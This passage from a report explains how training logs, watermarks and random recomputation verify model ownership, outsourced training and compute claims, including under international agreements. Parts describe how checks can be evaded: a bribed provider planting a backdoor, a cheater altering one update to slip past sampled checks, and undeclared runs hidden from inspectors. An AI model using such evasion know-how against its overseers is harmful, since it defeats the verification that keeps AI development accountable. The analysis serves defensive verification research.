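A can largely prevent this situation by committing during training instead of at the end. SciCheck's design does this with one Merkle root per epoch. If A had published a root every day from 1 April, it would have had 27 dated commitments before the theft, each covering that day's checkpoints. B first saw the weights on 28 April, so it can't have committed to the same checkpoints before then. The roots for the whole month total less than a kilobyte. Daily roots don't help against an insider who copies every checkpoint as it appears and gets it timestamped before A does, so A should publish each root before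 storing the files where many people can reach them.

### The rival model is an imitation

B may have copied A's model without ever having its weights. It could have sent the model many inputs, recorded the answers, and trained its own model to give the same answers. This is called model extraction, and the resulting copy is called a surrogate model.

If B's model learned from A's, both companies' logs can still be genuine. B drew its own starting weights, did its own training and arrived at different weights, perhaps with a different architecture. Both logs pass and correctly show that each company trained its own model, but they don't show that B's model learned from A's. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a log can't connect a model to its surrogate or prevent extraction.

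The log does protect A if B later claims A's model as its own. A has a timestamped record that predates the imitation and ends at A's exact weights, and B has no such record.

B's log might also show that B trained on answers from A's service. The log has to identify the training examples, so an arbitrator with the power to demand it could check whether their labels match the answers B received. This works only if A kept those answers and B hands over a truthful log, which B has little reason to volunteer.

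Unlike imitation, fine-tuning a stolen copy starts from A's weights. If everyone has to supply a chain of earlier logs, B's chain leads back to A, so Jia and colleagues extend their ownership guarantee to fine-tuned copies.

### Watermarks and dataset inference

Other methods look for traces of the original in the suspect model's behaviour. A developer usually watermarks a model by training it on trigger inputs with deliberately wrong labels. Another model that gives the same wrong answers probably derives from the watermarked one. Fingerprinting leaves training unchanged and looks for inputs to which the finished model already responds unusually. Dataset inference tests whether the suspect model behaves as if it had learned from the original's training data.

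| Method | What the owner needs before release | Fine-tuned copy | Imitation | Access to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training log | A log kept during training, with a timestamp | Detectable if the rival must account for its starting weights | Not detectable | Weights |
| Watermark | Triggers added in training, with a timestamp | Usually detectable, unless the rival removes the watermark | Sometimes detectable | Queries |
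| Fingerprint | Chosen inputs, with a timestamp | Usually detectable | Sometimes detectable | Queries |
| Dataset inference | The training data, with a timestamp | Usually detectable | Sometimes detectable | Queries |

These methods are clearly more useful than a log for testing a suspected imitation. They also work when the rival offers the model only as an online service, and the rival need not know about the test. However, watermarking slightly reduces a model's accuracy, and Jia and colleagues point out that rivals can sometimes remove the watermark or make it ineffective.

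A bigger problem is that the accuser may be dishonest. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 watermarking and fingerprinting schemes and tested five well-known ones, including dataset inference. In realistic settings, a malicious accuser could falsely claim independently trained models as their own under all five. One target was the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service. An early timestamp does not prevent this, because the accuser can prepare the evidence before the accused model exists. By contrast, a training log must end at a particular model's weights, so nobody can prepare one for a model they have never seen.

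If a suspect model has to match only a few triggers to count as stolen, the judge may flag innocent models, but if it has to match nearly all of them, a thief can alter the copy enough to avoid detection. Liu and colleagues consider a threshold between these the most sensible. The judge sets it by training some independent models and some copies, then averaging how often they match the triggers.

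Logs and watermarks complement each other. A watermark can be evidence that B's model derives from A's, and B can use a log to answer a false accusation by showing that it trained its model from random weights on its own data. *PoLO* combines the two by embedding watermarks during training, so that checking them also helps verify the training process.

### Disputes about a record in the training data

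People may also disagree about what data a model was trained on. Membership inference is a statistical test that predicts whether a given record, such as a person's photograph, was in the training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) proposed that a model's owner could contest the result with a training log. The log would show that training without the record could have produced practically the same model.

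They constructed valid logs of this kind for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. They could not do so for records very unlike the rest.

All of these records had been in the training data. The result weakens membership inference as evidence, but it also weakens the log, because a log can pass even when its list of training data is wrong. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) considers similar logs as evidence that a developer has deleted someone's data from a model. It points out that the verifier reduces the difference between two sets of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints may fall within the tolerance.

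An owner has a stronger case if it committed to the batch hashes before anyone asked about the record. Training Witnesses, a system by Liu and Sharma, is designed to prove, with formal guarantees, that a developer did not use particular data.

### Real disputes so far

Searches of the web and the research literature found no court, registry or company that had used proof-of-learning in a real dispute. Such searches would miss confidential arbitration, but regular use of the method would probably have left some trace.

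The closest case is from Beijing. In June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched an effect that turns users' faces into cartoon characters. Seven weeks later, Yiruike added a very similar effect to its B612 app. Douyin sued. It won the final appeal on 31 March 2025 under unfair competition law, not copyright law, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025).

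*科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook of technology disputes from a Beijing Communist Party legal affairs office, describes the evidence. Experts found that the two models were highly alike in structure, the data in their convolutional layers and other core features. The models' images even had similar flaws. Yiruike said that an outside developer had built its model independently, but could not produce adequate records of the development, training or tuning. The court ordered it to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs.

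Neither account mentions anyone replaying training. Comparing the models linked them, and the defence then failed because records were missing. If the outside developer really had trained the model from scratch, a log with an early timestamp would have been the evidence Yiruike needed.

A US court dismissed trade-secret claims by the AI company xAI against OpenAI before it had to consider how anyone would prove that OpenAI used stolen secrets. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects that question to be among the hardest in such cases.

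There is also no established place to register a model. *FIT-Print* (2025), a fingerprinting method designed to resist false claims, depends on a trusted institution to record timestamped fingerprints, and acknowledges that none exists yet. It suggests that patent offices or AI regulators could do this. A public ledger can already provide the date, but a court may give more weight to an official register.

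China has something similar for datasets. Since 2022, Beijing and more than twenty other provinces and cities have run trial registers of data as intellectual property. According to the Beijing casebook, in a dispute over 1,505 hours of recorded Mandarin speech, the courts accepted a certificate from such a register as initial evidence that the company held the data and had collected them lawfully, though the other side could still try to rebut it. Courts could reasonably treat a registered commitment to a training log the same way, so that a rival would have to produce earlier evidence.

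## Using a log to check outsourced training and compute claims

When a customer pays a provider to train a model, their contract usually settles who owns it, but the customer still wants to know whether the provider did the work. A training log is better suited to checking this than to resolving an ownership dispute, because the customer fixes the task before training begins. The verifier can check the log against an agreed specification, so a provider who left out data or used lower precision can't claim that this was the original plan.

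### From task to payment

The OVIG design by Su and colleagues covers the whole transaction:

1. The customer publishes the task and sets the payment aside. The provider puts down a deposit.
2. The provider trains, then publishes one Merkle root for the finished model and another for the ordered checkpoints.
3. A program hashes both roots together with a number that did not exist when the provider committed, such as the hash of a later ledger block. The result determines which segments the committee replays.
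4. The provider gets the payment and its deposit back only if every replay passes. If one fails, the part of the deposit that it forfeits must at least cover the committee's fee.

Su and colleagues run this on a blockchain, but a customer could do it without one. An escrow service could hold the money, a timestamping service could date the roots, and a public beacon could supply the random number.

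### When cheating pays

The committee replays only a sample, so some cheating will escape it. The payment and deposit have to make cheating a bad bet anyway. A provider who gets caught loses the payment R and the forfeited deposit L. If the audit catches it with probability p, cheating to save computation doesn't pay as long as

p × (R + L) > value of the computation saved

Suppose the training costs the provider $10,000, the customer pays $12,000, and the provider could lose a $5,000 deposit. The log has 1,000 segments, and the committee replays 29 of them.

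| Segments skipped | Computation saved | Chance of detection | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | 95.5% | $16,200 |
| 10 | $100 | 26% | $4,350 |
| 1 | $10 | 2.9% | $490 |

In every row, the expected penalty for skipping work far exceeds the saving, even without the deposit. In principle, replaying one randomly chosen segment would be enough to deter skipping. The chance of detection equals the skipped share of the run, so the expected penalty exceeds the saving whenever the payment and deposit together exceed the cost of the whole run. This assumes that a skipped segment always fails its replay and that the provider cares only about its average profit.

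Sabotage is a different matter, because the provider may gain far more than the computation it saves. The full condition of Su and colleagues includes this private gain, V, and the probability r that the audit wrongly rejects an honest job:

(p − r)(R + L) > computation saved + (1 − p)V

Suppose a third party offers the provider $50,000 to plant a backdoor, and the provider can do this within one segment. With p at 2.9% and r at 0.5%, the deposit would have to be about $2 million to deter it. An honest provider would then have a 0.5% chance of losing $2 million, an expected loss of about $10,000 on a job that earns it $2,000, so a sensible provider would refuse the job. The condition ensures only that honest training pays better than dishonest training, so a customer should check separately that honest training is worthwhile for the provider.

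Replaying half the segments would lower the required deposit to about $38,500, if r stayed the same. So deposits work well against laziness, but a customer who fears sabotage has to pay for far more replay.

The condition also slightly understates how well a deposit deters rare cheating. A dishonest provider can still be falsely rejected on the segments it computed honestly, so cheating always adds to its risk of rejection. The condition leaves this out, and so wrongly implies that no deposit can deter a provider if p is below r.

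A customer can avoid deposits by giving the same job to several providers. *Verde* guarantees the correct result if at least one provider is honest, whereas OVIG needs an honest majority on its committee. However, the customer pays for the whole training run at least twice.

### Untrusted workers in a shared run

In 2021, Jia and colleagues considered outsourced training in which many workers share one run. Each worker receives a few batches, takes some training steps and regularly synchronizes its weights with the developer's. The developer is the verifier, and it doesn't need to test the starting weights because it supplied them.

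The developer has to check quickly, because other workers soon build on a bad result and a late discovery means returning to an earlier checkpoint. If the developer replays 5% of the results at random, a worker who always returns bad weights will get an average of 19 bad results through before the developer catches one. The developer could limit the damage in the meantime by using a training method that tolerates a certain number of bad workers. Jia and colleagues proposed using PoL to check workers' results but didn't test this on a distributed run.

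A large model can now be trained over the internet by participants who don't have to be on an approved list. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant 72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters that about 20 participants trained this way on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant had eight B200 GPUs, so a verifier would need a similar machine to replay one participant's work at full speed.

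### Estimating computation from a log

A log can also support a claim about quantity. The rule of thumb is again six operations per parameter and token: two to compute the prediction and about four to compute the gradient. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10^22 operations

The verifier can get both numbers from the log by counting the weights in a checkpoint and multiplying the tokens per batch by the number of steps. If the run goes through its data several times, every pass counts. If the model uses only part of its weights for each token, only those weights count. The formula also leaves out some smaller operations, so the parties should agree on a counting rule beforehand.

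Suppose this log has 1,000 segments, each covering 2 billion tokens. Replaying 29 of them repeats 2.9% of the run, or 58 billion tokens, and takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations. On GPUs that each perform 400 trillion operations per second, the original run takes about 58,000 GPU-hours and the replay takes about 1,700.

Replaying 29 randomly drawn segments has about a 95% chance of exposing a prover who skipped 10% of the work. If all 29 pass, the verifier can therefore be fairly confident that the prover did at least 90% of the work, or 7.6 × 10^22 operations. Raising this to 99%, or 8.3 × 10^22 operations, takes about 260 replays. Both figures assume that a skipped segment will fail its replay, which is doubtful if the prover knows how to forge a log.

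Regulators focus on much larger runs. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which places it under stricter rules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. The European threshold is about 120 times the size of the run in the example and about 20 times that of Covenant 72B, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations.

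Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement of rules on training compute depends on what developers report about themselves. A verified log would be an improvement because it supports the claim that the reported training took place, but it doesn't show that the developer did no other training.

### "At least" and "no more than"

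A sound log is evidence that somebody used at least a certain amount of computation on a model, which is what a customer wants to know. A regulator applying a threshold needs to know that the developer used no more than a certain amount, and a sample of replays is much weaker evidence for that.

If the prover skipped one of 1,000 segments and the verifier didn't replay it, the verifier's compute estimate is too high by a thousandth. If the prover instead did extra training in that segment, the estimate could be too low by any amount. A very large addition would probably move the weights suspiciously far, but a moderate one might not.

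The verifier can partly rule out hidden training by replaying the whole log. If the starting weights come from a verifiable seed and every segment matches exactly, the logged steps are enough to explain the final weights. Even then, the log leaves out abandoned runs, experiments to choose the settings, and any computation used to produce the training data, such as having a larger model write it. Whether these count toward the compute total depends on the rule being checked.

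A bigger problem is that the developer may have trained other models. An accurate log of a small model is no evidence that the developer didn't also train a large one in another building. To rule that out, a regulator needs to know what hardware the developer has and how all of it was used.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes such an approach, called AI compute accounting, in which a verifier checks that permitted activities account for all large-scale use of AI hardware. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 400 trillion operations per second. In 90 days they can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If verified logs account for 60% of this, the other 40% is about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough for a secret training run above the European threshold. The company would have to show that it left this capacity idle or used it for something permitted, such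 as serving customers.

Logs help account for part of the total compute by showing the minimum that went to declared runs, which is the bound inspectors need here. If the company really spent 1.9 × 10^25 operations on declared runs, it can't have used the same GPU time for something else. An inflated log is therefore dangerous, because it could hide undeclared work. But the accounting works only if the inspectors know about all the GPUs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating AI hardware as a separate goal from showing that known hardware isn't running a large training job.

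### Training transcripts for regulators

In 2023, Choi and colleagues adapted PoL so that a developer could prove to auditors and regulators which data it had trained on. An auditor who knows the training data can look for dangerous abilities more effectively, for example if the data included texts on writing cyber-exploits, and can check whether the developer used the safety data it advertised. The auditor can also estimate the computation used in training from the size of the dataset.

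The developer hands over a training transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. A regulator could replay it all, but Choi and colleagues observe that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined. They therefore looked for tests that use little enough computing power to run on every segment, reserving replay for segments that look suspicious.

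The main test measures how strongly the model has temporarily overfitted to recent text. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, the memorization score is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

A passage's score is the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on the passage, so losses of 3.2 and 3.0 give a score of 0.2. In an honest transcript, the average score for a segment's data is highest at the checkpoint right after that segment. The verifier only has to run the model on some of the data, without training it. With 1% of the data, the new tests take about 1.3% of the original run's computation, not counting replays.

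A related test estimates how much of the declared data the developer left out. The verifier measures how much the memorization score rose during the segment for declared passages and for unseen ones, then finds the value that 10% of the unseen passages fall below. Missing passages should behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If only 5% of the declared passages fall below it, at most about half of the declared passages can be missing. When Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data left out, the test could distinguish even the 5% omission from honest training.

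Undeclared data are much harder to detect, because the verifier can't test passages it doesn't know about. It can detect them only if they cause an unusually large change in the weights. In the GPT-2 experiments, this change was visible with 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% more of a different kind (computer code). Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. Like the compute estimate, the tests are much better at showing that a developer did at least what it declared than at showing that it did nothing else.

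The regulator must also be trustworthy, since it receives the developer's data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest the developer could hand over only hashes of these files at first, then supply the files themselves on a secure cluster during verification. They leave the design of this arrangement to others.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma avoid handing over the transcript by moving the replay to the trainer's own machines. In their Training Witnesses system, from September 2026, a program runs alongside the training and does the following at every update:

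1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the update, and of the new weights and optimizer state after it.
2. It hashes this record to decide whether to check the update. In the experiments, the chance was 1%. The trainer can't know the decision before the record is complete.
3. If the update is due for a check, the program restores the earlier state, runs the declared update again and compares the results.
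4. It signs the record, links it to the previous one, and replaces the signing key so that nobody can use the old key to rewrite the record later.

To fingerprint the weights, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the product. This is fast enough to do at every update. Liu and Sharma prove that a cheater would have to alter many weights to change the matrix without changing the product.

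The public verifier does no training and needs only one processor core. It checks the signatures, the links between records and the results of the random checks, and confirms that the finished model's fingerprint appears in the records. It can also check whether the trainer used a particular piece of text, because the program records hashes of short overlapping stretches of the data. This check can show that a text wasn't used as well as that it was, whereas the memorization tests can't show that a text wasn't used.

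The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a language model with 2 billion parameters. Repeating 1% of the updates should add only about 1% to the computation, so most of the slowdown presumably comes from recording and copying. Liu and Sharma also replaced, added and removed training data in test runs. The system caught these changes almost every time at the amounts that earlier research had found harmful, including the additions that Choi and colleagues' method often missed.

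However, the test changes were spread evenly over the run. If a trainer alters k updates and the program checks each update with a probability of 1%, the chance that it checks none of the altered ones is 0.99^k, which is about 1% for 459 altered updates, 37% for 100, and 99% for one. Liu and Sharma write that a cheater would need 100 full training runs on average to get one past the checks, but this is true only if the cheater alters around 460 updates. A cheater who alters one will usually succeed on the first attempt.

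The system also depends on the trainer being unable to change, copy or imitate the part of the program that does the signing. The trainer has full control of the machine, so Liu and Sharma obfuscate that part and assume this is enough. The assumption seems reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models they built, but it is much riskier when the trainer is a large company or a government that can study the program for months. Their formal proof relies instead on a cryptographic method, which they replaced in the practical version to make it faster.

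Training Witnesses offers somewhat more than an ordinary log for checking compute claims, because its records run from a known starting state to the finished weights. They confirm the updates in that model's history and also put an upper limit on their number, though only as reliably as the sampling allows. They can't reveal a run that the trainer never connected to the program.

### Recomputation in agreements between countries

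The most demanding proposals concern treaties. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying, and neither would give the other its models. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how random recomputation might work under these conditions.

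Simple devices on a data centre's network cables would hash all traffic in and out of a group of servers. The other country would receive only the hashes. Later it could pick some at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data and repeat the computation behind them. This applies PoL's commitment and random audit to everything the servers do instead of to one declared training run.

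Recomputation tests the computation itself, whereas power meters and similar sensors can give only a rough idea of what a data centre is doing. These sensors reveal fewer secrets, but they can't show which model ran or on what data. Cankaya expects that even an accurate total of training operations would be too coarse to expose secret development. Saved records also let inspectors re-examine old evidence with better software, so a cheater has to worry about future methods too.

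The most obvious objection is secrecy, because an ordinary PoL verifier sees weights and data, which no country would show to a rival. Cankaya proposes keeping the replay inside the operator's own building. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the other country and one by a third party, would repeat the same work without any outside connection. Only a short verdict could leave, and only if all the sets agreed on it. The faster machines that do the replay would not receive the claimed result, so a compromised one couldn't copy it. Nobody has yet built and attacked a complete system of this kind.

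The original and replayed results have to match exactly, but Cankaya argues that a verifier can use different hardware to imitate the original order of operations if the operator records its full set-up. The existing program for this is a slow demonstration for running models rather than training them, which would be a much larger job.

Undeclared work is the hardest problem. Recomputing a declared job can't reveal a second job on the same GPUs or on GPUs the inspectors have never seen. For known machines, Cankaya proposes physical guards, control of every cable, and memory tests. In a memory test, the inspectors fill a machine's memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it at short notice, which leaves no room for a hidden program. Training is harder to monitor than everyday use of a model because the GPUs in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, so the monitored area may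 have to include the entire cluster.

A failed check would be politically delicate because it might mean cheating, a software bug or a memory error. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of computations a day, so even one false alarm per million would mean at least one every day. The two countries would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch before calling it a violation.

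As in outsourced training, deterrence between countries requires the chance of detection times the penalty for getting caught to exceed the gain from cheating. But a country can't put down a deposit that matches a decisive military advantage, so this case resembles the bribed provider more than the lazy one, and the chance of detection needs to be high.

Researchers have made more progress on checking the use of finished models than on checking training. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes a prototype that recomputes a model's outputs despite numerical differences. It lists evidence of how much computation training used as a direction for future research, and notes that many of the methods are not ready to use at scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to prove training computation cryptographically, which would remove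 the need to show anyone the data. Liu and Sharma describe that work as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot system for recomputation. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, it recommends combining such technology with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. That seems right, because an undeclared data centre produces no log to replay, and inspectors would have to learn of it from these other sources.
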